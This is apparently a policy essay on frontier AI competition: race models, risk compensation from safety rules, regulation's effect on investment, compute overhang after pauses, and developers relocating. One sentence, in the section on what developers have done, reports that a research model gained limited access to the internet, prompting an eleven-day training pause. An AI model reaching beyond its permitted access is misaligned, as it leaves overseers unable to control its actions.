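Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Nothing can go wrong while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, the firms risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Let λ stand for the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. There are three cases:

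- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they might race or might keep to a safe pace, and either pattern can sustain itself.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace can sustain itself and unconditional racing can't.

These limits are the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 if both firms slow and 1 if only one does.

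In the middle case, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one example, where λ is 0.9, the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing throughout. The leader gets a short period of safety, loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. If the rival had slowed down after catching up, both firms would have stayed safe permanently.

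This makes a rival's immediate reaction hard to interpret. In the version where the firms end up cooperating, the follower still races at top speed until it catches up. Someone who watched only that stage would conclude that restraint had let a competitor win.

The firms can sustain a safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. The threat is weaker if they can hide what they have built. Suppose a company releases its models six months after developing them, and nobody outside sees them before then. If safety advances at half of top speed, a company that secretly starts racing gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. So in the middle case, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten it by letting outside evaluators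 track their internal work.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race in their model more dangerous, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use information to detect a rival breaking away and respond. Frontier companies release new models many times a year, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's set-up. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly how much capability is safe, which real developers don't know.

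### An experiment with 338 players

All these models assume people work out their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how 338 people recruited online behaved. Participants played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than any single round.

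Choosing Unsafe created a risk that the winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and only a player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People didn't choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

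The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied their rivals. When a player had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead also seemed to choose Unsafe less often. But that pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only barely, so the paper's title overemphasizes falling behind.

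If these patterns are real, they suggest that one player's restraint leads a rival to play more safely. When a player holds back, the opponent sees a Safe move and gains a lead, both of which are associated with safer play. The player who holds back sees an unsafe move and falls behind, and may be tempted to abandon restraint.

However, this is weak evidence about AI companies. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Each player's choices affect the other's later choices, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. And a reckless player could deprive the opponent of the prize but couldn't hurt both players, so the game left out the shared danger that gives rivals in the models a reason to slow down.

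### What developers have done

Anthropic is the clearest real case of a developer loosening a commitment because of competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

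Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic was acting on a prediction, as the policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Even if rivals don't speed up, a pause could fail to reduce the risk, depending on which developer pauses. Gan's three developers are equally dangerous, so a pause by any one of them removes almost a third of the hazard. If the developer that paused were the most careful and caused only a tenth of the hazard, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71% before anyone responded. Losing that developer's safety research could easily cancel this gain of 4 percentage points.

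Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on an anti-regulatory political climate and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. It had also found its own capability thresholds more ambiguous than expected, and often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. This is a serious problem for the kind of cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because companies can't easily punish a rival for crossing a threshold if they can't tell whether it has been crossed.

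The same announcement contains some evidence that rivals copy a developer's restraint. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in saying that others followed its example, and publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development. Still, the competitors' response seems to have added to the policy's effect in this case.

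Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had included a similar exception since October 2024. Under its newer policy, Anthropic also aims to follow the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

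Clauses like these resemble the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back for as long as the other does. They could discourage a developer from cutting safeguards, because its competitors might follow. But the threat works only on a company that would rather everyone stayed careful. If a newcomer doesn't care and releases a dangerous model anyway, several careful companies could relax their safeguards in response.

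OpenAI has since shown that a leading developer can stop for a short time. In November 2026, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. We can learn little from this pause about how rivals would respond to a longer one, because eleven days is too short for a competitor to build a data centre or even change its research plans much.

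It also did OpenAI little harm by the standards of Gan's model. In a level race between three developers, falling eleven days behind would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 32.7%, while falling a year behind would lower it to 17%. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulators' involvement. Under the model, the loss from a year-long pause is a strong commercial reason for them to think so, even if their rivals never speed up.

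## Can a safety requirement lead developers to take more risk?

A safety rule can lose part of its effect even if it applies to every developer and they all obey it. A company that has met the requirement may release a more powerful model than it would otherwise have dared to, or build the next one faster. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because something has become safer.

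### Seat belts and racing drivers

In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effect on road deaths in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used earlier trends to project the number of deaths without the rules, and found that the actual number was about the same. Fewer people died inside cars than he projected, but more pedestrians did, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and took less care. On these results, the offset share for road deaths was about 1.

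Later research was more favorable to seat belts. American states began requiring drivers to wear them at different times from the mid-1980s, so Alma Cohen and Liran Einav could compare states with and without a law. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), they found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly.

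The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, doesn't think the idea is disproved by the many studies that have found little or no risk compensation. Drivers would obviously take more care if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at their chest. They may also need years to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study of the first few years would miss any later response. The evidence for compensation seems strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster can win a race. AI developers have more in common with racing drivers than with commuters, who gain a few minutes at most by driving faster.

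### When safer technology raises the risk

Trammell uses a simple model to work out how large the response could be. Other people do an amount of safety work, S. A developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is the value of having no AI system at all, compared with a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

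e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

and the best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

If k is 0, the developer always sets capability, C, equal to safety work, S. Doubling the safety work therefore doubles the capability, so the risk stays at 63% and the offset share is exactly 1.

A developer would normally prefer life without AI to a catastrophe, which makes k positive. The table shows what happens when k is 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3:

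| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Risk, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Risk, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 3 | 17% |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, the risk would fall from 39% to 22% if the developer kept capability at 1. Instead, the developer raises capability to 3 and the risk rises to 53%, an offset share of about 1.8. This choice is rational for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but everyone else shares the harm from a catastrophe and may get little of the payoff.

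Aircraft followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and very few people would die in crashes. Planes first became safe enough for many people to use, and then safer still. By then, flying more recklessly would have saved passengers little time or money, so the later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on any given flight. The limit of 3 in the table has the same effect, because once the developer reaches it, nothing offsets further safety work.

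These percentages depend on a formula that Trammell chose for convenience, so they aren't estimates of anything. But the question of how far safety concerns are holding a developer back still matters in real cases, because a developer that is already going as fast as it usefully can has no room to respond to a requirement by speeding up.

Compensation can increase risk when a developer overestimates a safety gain. Suppose k is 0 and safety work doubles S, but the developer believes S has quadrupled. The developer then quadruples capability, and the risk rises from 63% to 86%. Audits like those in Illinois could lead to the same mistake because they don't assess the quality of a company's safety standards. Executives who treat a clean report as proof of low risk could compensate for safety they don't have. An evaluation that reveals an unexpected danger should have the opposite effect.

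### Are AI developers holding back?

Trammell suggests that risk compensation may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. But in 2024 he guessed that safety concerns weren't yet holding developers back much, though they might as systems became more dangerous.

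Developers have shown some restraint since then, including OpenAI's eleven-day pause in the autumn of 2026. Company policies can also explicitly link safeguards to capability. Anthropic's original promise to pause was designed to let the company continue to the next level of capability once it had finished the safeguards. This reduces risk only if the safeguards are good enough for the stronger model.

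Robert Trager and colleagues describe the developer's choice as a safety-performance tradeoff. At any given time, a developer can achieve only up to a certain performance at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lets it have the same performance with less risk, more performance with the same risk, or a smaller improvement in both. Competition pushes it to use more of the gain to increase performance.

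Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of this model with Trager, points out an exception. If better performance is already too expensive to pursue, a breakthrough can only make the system safer. Safety research may help most when developers care least about safety, because they are already close to that limit. The group says that a breakthrough can even raise total risk in the model, but considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". That result requires a breakthrough that works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race.

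In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that safety efforts can also backfire in a different model, where two states race to deploy a dangerous technology. They conclude that when rivals are not using the technology's riskiest versions, efforts to make those versions safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation".

Each state in this race can wait, deploy the most powerful version it has, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one example, one state is ahead and losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state uses it. Both wait, and they deploy the weaker version only if the state that is behind catches up. By the model's formulas, the race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster.

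Researchers then reduce the risk from the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. Both states immediately deploy it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. The improvement had no direct effect at first because neither state was using that version. Even a reduction to 5% would leave the overall chance of disaster slightly higher than it was at the start.

More hostile rivals would have deployed the powerful version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. AI companies are presumably less hostile to each other than rival military powers are, so the result is more worrying in their case. But the jump from 4% to 17% is so large partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. A company that can adjust its plans in small steps should respond more gradually.

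### Gan's numbers for a safety requirement

A government could require developers to reserve a share of their computing power for safety research. In the three-developer race that Gan models, raising this share from 5% to 25% leads developers to increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. But the probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%.

Gan doesn't report what the probability would be if developers kept capability research at 50%, but interpolating between his other results gives about 46%. The direct effect is then 29 percentage points and the remaining effect is 21, so the offset share is roughly a quarter. Research at 75% leaves no computing power for customers, but the model doesn't count the lost revenue. Real developers need that revenue, so they would probably raise research by less.

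The response is similar when safety research becomes more productive, for instance because of better methods:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Capability research after developers respond | Risk after developers respond | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 0.33 |
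| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 0.29 |

At 1.25 times the baseline, a possible gain of 12 percentage points shrinks to about 9. The offset is partial in each case, and people are still much safer than without the improvement.

The developers speed up because safety research has already dealt with much of the danger, so an extra month of delay reduces the risk by less. They also speed up if safety research becomes less productive. When its productivity is three quarters of the baseline, they learn too little from a month of waiting to make it worthwhile, so they put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk rises to 89%.

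Compensation also occurs without a race. Under a common rule, making safety research 1.25 times as productive raises the best research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. In this model, the choice of pace matters far more than the safety share. With 25% of computing power going to safety, the risk is 4.1% under a common rule and 53.6% in a race.

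### A weak rule for the companies that adapt a model

A rule can also reduce safety even if it doesn't make anyone feel safer. Many businesses adapt a general-purpose model that another company trained. For example, a medical software company might add clinical data and run its own tests. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule for the company that adapts a model can lead the original developer to do less to make it safe.

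In their model, events happen in this order:

1. The government announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the adapter or both.
2. The maker decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, or drops out.
3. The adapter sees the result and decides how much to add, or drops out.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two companies share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety.

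In the simplest example, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, which the maker and the adapter split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose the government now requires the adapter to bring the product's safety to at least 0.4. The product already passes at 0.5, but the maker knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 however little safety the maker adds. If the maker adds none, it saves its cost of 0.0625 and loses only 0.05 in revenue (half of the 0.1 drop in safety). The adapter then provides the whole 0.4 and no more, which raises its cost from 0.0625 to 0.16. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

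Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example. Below 0.375, the maker would lose too much revenue by cutting its contribution, and above 0.5, the rule forces safety up. Letting the companies negotiate their revenue shares doesn't remove the problem.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for the adapter backfires whenever costs follow a quadratic formula like this one and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In their model, a rule can't backfire if it applies only to the maker, or if its minimum is higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. It also can't backfire if they would have provided no safety, because there would be no safety to reduce.

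A stronger rule for both companies can leave both better off. Suppose the maker must raise safety to 0.5 and the adapter must raise it to 1. Each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue from safety, for a profit of 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without a rule. They wouldn't do this voluntarily because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the revenue. The adapter could promise to add 0.5, but it moves last and would earn more by adding 0.25. The rule lets the maker rely on the adapter's contribution. But if the minimum is too high, one company drops out and there is no product.

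The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on developers, and in this model such rules don't backfire. A rule is more likely to backfire if it covers only businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, and requires little more than they already do.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that an adapter can make up for whatever the maker leaves out. That is plausible for errors in medical advice, but a software company can't easily remove what a model has learned about making a weapon. Adapting a model can also weaken its safeguards, a possibility the researchers mention but leave out of their calculations.

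### Subsidising careful developers

If developers respond to safety requirements by taking more risk, a government might prefer to help the most careful developer win the race, perhaps by providing cheap computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that this doesn't reliably make the race safer.

In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. A subsidy pays for more performance and more safety, so its effect on risk depends on which grows faster.

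For example, suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and a developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster doubles the computing power for both. If a 1% improvement in performance worsens the system's odds of avoiding disaster by 1.5%, the chance of disaster rises to nearly 12%. If the same improvement worsens those odds by only 0.5%, the chance of disaster falls to about 8.5%.

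A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk as low as the government likes, because rivals can hardly compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a more capable system also earned more money, even a developer with no serious rivals would have a reason to keep improving performance.

Smaller subsidies reduce risk less reliably. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A government would therefore need to know how much more safety-conscious the developer is, but every developer has a reason to present itself as more careful than its rivals.

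### Testing the models

All of these results come from equations and simulations whose values the researchers chose or took from other people's judgments. Trammell knew of no estimates of risk compensation for existential risks when he wrote his notes.

Compensation by frontier developers will be hard to measure. Cohen and Einav could compare states that had seat-belt laws with states that didn't, but the same few AI companies sell in California, New York and Illinois and will have to follow all three states' laws. A researcher could check whether a company releases models sooner after it improves its safeguards, but the company might have improved them because a release was coming.

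The backfire that Laufer and colleagues describe should be easier to test, because thousands of businesses adapt AI models and the rules they face differ between industries and countries. If a government introduces a weak requirement for medical software, researchers could check whether model makers then do less safety testing for medical uses than for uses the rule doesn't cover.

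## Does regulation drive AI investment elsewhere?

Investors can respond to a safety rule even if the developers they fund comply. Suppose a new rule leads a fund to cancel a planned $1 billion investment in a covered developer. If the fund invests the money in a developer outside the rule's reach, which trains a similar model with fewer precautions, that offsets part of the rule's effect. If the fund buys an office block instead, the covered developer has less to spend and no other developer has more. That is a cost, but it doesn't offset the rule's effect, and people who want AI to develop more slowly may welcome it. The fund could also invest in a competitor under the same rule, which would still apply to the work the money pays for.

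People who warn that regulation drives investment away seldom say which of these they mean. Researchers also struggle to separate them, because they usually compare deals in one place with deals in another and can't see what happened to the money that didn't arrive.

### Venture capital after the GDPR

The best measurements come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law adopted in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 to study the law's effect on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for shares.

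The study used a triple-difference design, comparing investment before and after the law, in industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't, and in Europe and the United States. A general slump in Europe would hit both kinds of industry, and a worldwide loss of interest in data companies would also affect America, so neither should distort the result. In Europe's data-dependent industries, funding rounds that included American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

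A relative fall in European investment doesn't show whether investors moved their money to the United States or stopped investing it. Suppose American investors make 100 deals a year on each side of the Atlantic. If they move 10 from Europe to the United States, the totals become 90 and 110, and Europe has fallen by 18% relative to the United States. If they cancel 18 European deals without replacing them, the totals become 82 and 100, which is the same relative fall.

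The 19.2% also leaves out joint deals between American and European investors. In an earlier version of the study, which used a simpler comparison between the EU and the United States, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such deals became about 37% more likely. Americans often joined as junior partners to a European lead investor who knew the local rules, so some of the money that seemed to leave may have come back through these deals. The number of EU deals led by Americans fell by 21%, and the amount invested in them fell by 13%. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of that version, puts the loss at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the pullback eased over time.

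Advocates have quoted this kind of result carelessly. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reported in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (November 2018) that this investment had dropped by more than 50% since the GDPR took effect. The figure came from an early study that covered only a few months of enforcement and measured the change relative to American companies.

The GDPR's effect on investment is a poor guide to the effect of the American frontier AI laws. The GDPR applies to start-ups of every size, and in 2018 many of them couldn't tell what it required. The courts hadn't yet tested its main terms, and platforms such as Facebook and Google announced how they would comply only around the deadline. American investors without European lawyers had good reason to prefer companies closer to home. The American laws mainly cover a few very large developers, whose investors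 can easily afford legal advice. The GDPR result is more relevant to European start-ups under the AI Act, particularly new ones, since new companies lost more funding after the GDPR than those that had raised money before.

The effect of moving investment also depends on what a law protects. The GDPR covers people in the EU wherever a company is based, so they keep their privacy protections when an investor switches from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston. But a catastrophe caused by AI could cross borders, as carbon dioxide does, so money that moves to a developer that an AI rule doesn't cover could undo some of the safety the rule provides.

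### Early evidence on the EU AI Act

The most direct evidence on the AI Act itself comes from medicine. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked at approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, new patent filings and venture funding for AI healthcare companies over six years, before and after the EU announced the Act. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average levels in OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries. The OECD tracks venture capital in AI, so the exception may well concern funding, but a difference in averages doesn't show that the Act caused it.

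This counts against the idea that investors left as soon as they heard about the Act. It is weaker evidence of what they will do once the Act's main duties for medical devices apply, because those duties hadn't begun in the years studied.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) examined why Europe spends less on research and development than America, a gap of 1.40% of GDP in 2023. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they attributed 1.7% of the gap to regulation, with an error range of −4.0% to 9.7%. They put most of the gap down to fragmented capital markets, a smaller high-tech sector and lower public spending on research.

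This is weak evidence that AI safety rules don't drive investment away, because the paper measures regulation with a general OECD index of barriers to competition, which has little to do with AI safety. Its data also end before the AI Act became law. The shares it assigns to the various causes add up to about 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the causes, so each share is only a rough guide. Even 1.7% of the 2023 gap is roughly €4 billion a year, given an EU economy of about €17 trillion.

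The paper also reports that applications for core AI patents rose faster in the EU than in the United States after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. But its data cover only one year after the proposal, and the EU was spending heavily on AI research and chips around the same time.

Europe was already short of capital for AI. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI received 34% of the €1.33 trillion in American venture capital between 2020 and 2025 (about €450 billion) and 18% of Europe's €252 billion (about €45 billion). If both had put the same share into AI, American AI investment would still have been more than five times Europe's, and an AI law can hardly explain that part of the gap.

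But this shortage makes Europe more vulnerable to the response the GDPR studies found. EU investors' share falls to 26% in AI deals above €25 million, and most late-stage money comes from the United States and Britain. If American investors lost interest, few European funds could replace them in a large round.

### What founders and investors predict

People in the industry expected much more damage. The *AI Act Impact Survey*, conducted in 2022 by the German initiative appliedAI, covered 113 European AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. Half the start-ups thought the draft Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 73% of the investors expected it to make European AI start-ups less competitive. COCIR, a trade association of medical equipment makers, predicted that the Act would raise compliance costs by 30% to 40% and that European patients would wait three times as long as Americans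 for AI devices.

These survey answers don't commit anyone to act on them, and respondents who want a lighter law have a reason to sound pessimistic. The people most worried about a law are also the most likely to fill in a survey about it. Even an honest answer covers only one investor's plans. If that investor stays away and start-ups get cheaper as a result, another may buy in.

Interviews are better for finding out which parts of a law cause trouble. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* used 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, start-ups and campaigners to look for ways to simplify the AI Act. A study of this kind can identify clauses that contradict each other, but it can't show how much investment those clauses drive away.

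Industry predictions still have some value. Companies warned that the GDPR would deter investors, and to some extent it did. The medical study doesn't refute COCIR's prediction, which was about what would happen once the duties applied.

### When a rule attracts money

Uncertainty about a future rule can hold back more investment than the rule itself. Suppose a new data centre would earn a developer $300 million before the cost of complying with a safety law. Congress will decide on the law in a year, and compliance will cost the developer either nothing or $500 million, with equal odds. Building now has an expected profit of $50 million. Waiting has an expected profit of about $150 million, less the cost of the delay, because the developer can choose not to build if compliance would cost $500 million.

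Suppose instead that Congress passes a law today that will definitely cost the developer $250 million, the same as the average. The developer makes $50 million by building now and learns nothing by waiting, so it builds. The near-identical state laws might help investors in this way, but there is no good evidence yet that they have. The GDPR shows that a vague law can add uncertainty at first, and the later easing of the American pullback suggests that some of that uncertainty faded.

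### Who can afford to comply

A compliance cost that is the same for every company takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, so a rule can push capital towards large incumbents. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies by their exposure to the GDPR, measured by how much their industries sold to Europe. The GDPR reduced the profits of exposed companies by about 8% on average, and those of small technology companies by nearly twice as much, but it hardly affected large technology companies.

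The cost of complying with frontier AI rules looks small by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost a leading company about $25 million, based on the budgets of two non-profits that do similar work. That is 0.1% of the cost of training a next-generation model, which the post puts at a forecast $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told the blog that 1% was more realistic, counting staff time, complexity and delay.

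Revenue is a more reliable basis for comparison than a forecast of training costs. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, $25 million is about 0.1%. For one at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, it is 5%, and a start-up with revenue of $10 million couldn't pay it. The threshold mostly avoids this problem and may even favour small companies slightly. The same post expresses more concern about rules for the many organisations that use AI. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, required yearly impact assessments from institutions such as schools and hospitals that used AI to make decisions.

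If capital does become more concentrated, customers may pay higher prices, but the safety rule may be just as effective. In Gan's race model, a catastrophe is less likely with two developers than with three, so a rule that led investors to abandon the third developer would make people safer than its drafters had planned.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

Another worry is that investment would continue during a pause in AI development. Chipmakers would keep making better chips and companies would keep building data centres, so developers could train far larger models as soon as the pause ended. People in AI call this a compute overhang. A jump to much stronger models might leave less time to study each new level of capability than steady progress would.

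*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives formulas for how quickly developers would catch up after a pause. As in the race model, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. If developers pause for a year at the start, they resume with four times as much computing power. The table applies the formulas to this case and to two others in which investors buy fewer chips during the pause and growth then returns to normal.

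| Computing power after a 12-month pause | Months from restart to finish | Delay to the finish | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 18 | 12 months | 0 |
| Doubled | 14.4 | 8.4 months | 0.30 |
| Quadrupled | 11.2 | 5.2 months | 0.56 |

If chips accumulate at the usual rate, catching up cancels more than half of the delay. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expected far worse, arguing that a three-year pause would make the next training run effectively about 32,000 times larger. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain from better chips, a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an 8-fold rise in spending. But the chip figure assumes three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, and Nvidia has been releasing one roughly every two years.

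The post argues that a pause would reduce investment in everything that AI progress needs, including chip research, factories and new researchers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives this some support. It predicts that investors will fund larger computing projects a step at a time, checking what the latest products earn before committing more. During a pause, developers would have no new models to sell, so the next step would be harder to justify.

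There is little historical evidence of sudden catch-up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely advanced between 1939 and 1963 because of the war and its aftermath. Drivers then began using jet engines, which had improved enormously in the meantime, and the record rose rapidly for two years. But very few of the technologies had gone through an imposed pause that later ended, so the search could easily have missed a real effect. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that sudden catch-up also requires the limit to end abruptly. A government could prevent sudden catch-up by raising the limit in stages.

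How many chips accumulate during a pause depends partly on what companies are still allowed to do. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would let them use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money, which makes a pause easier to accept, but they would also have a reason to keep buying chips that they could later use for training. Opponents who argue that a pause would both drive investors out of AI and leave a huge stock of unused computing power need to explain who would pay for those chips.

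A shorter delay can still reduce danger. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. Developers later pass through the most dangerous stages faster, so those systems are in use for less time before the period ends. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because the systems already in use are dangerous. This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally risky however fast it comes, which people who worry about an overhang doubt.

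The benefit of a pause is much larger if companies spend it on safety research. Across ten sets of assumptions about how that research works, Gan finds that such a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points.

Accumulating chips may do more harm by making a pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together, with one six months behind the other. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six months, leaving the other country less than half as long to notice and respond.

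## Would AI development move abroad or fall to foreign rivals?

A developer can respond to a rule by moving its headquarters or its training to another country, or it can stop selling a product where the rule applies. It can also stay and lose ground to a foreign company the rule doesn't cover. Politicians tend to call all of this "driving AI abroad," but it matters a great deal whether a rule applies where a model is developed or where it is sold.

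| Response | Rule based on place of development | Rule based on place of sale |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters moves, engineers and data centres stay | Still applies, unless it covers only companies based there | Still applies |
| Training moves abroad | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Developer withdraws a product | Still applies | No longer applies |
| Foreign rival gains ground without moving | Never applied to the rival | Applies only if the rival sells there |

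Moving a headquarters can change very little. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California, in 2023. Moving the training of AI models is closer to what polluters do when they relocate to a country with weaker rules, but New York's law would still apply to a model sold in New York, and the EU's AI Act to one sold in the EU.

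A developer can escape a rule based on place of sale by withdrawing its product from the jurisdiction. But if the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, people there lose the product and may still face the danger, because the developer can sell the same model elsewhere. A developer could also escape both kinds of rule by training a model abroad and using it only for its own research.

### Threats to leave

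In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced a Dublin office that September and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025.

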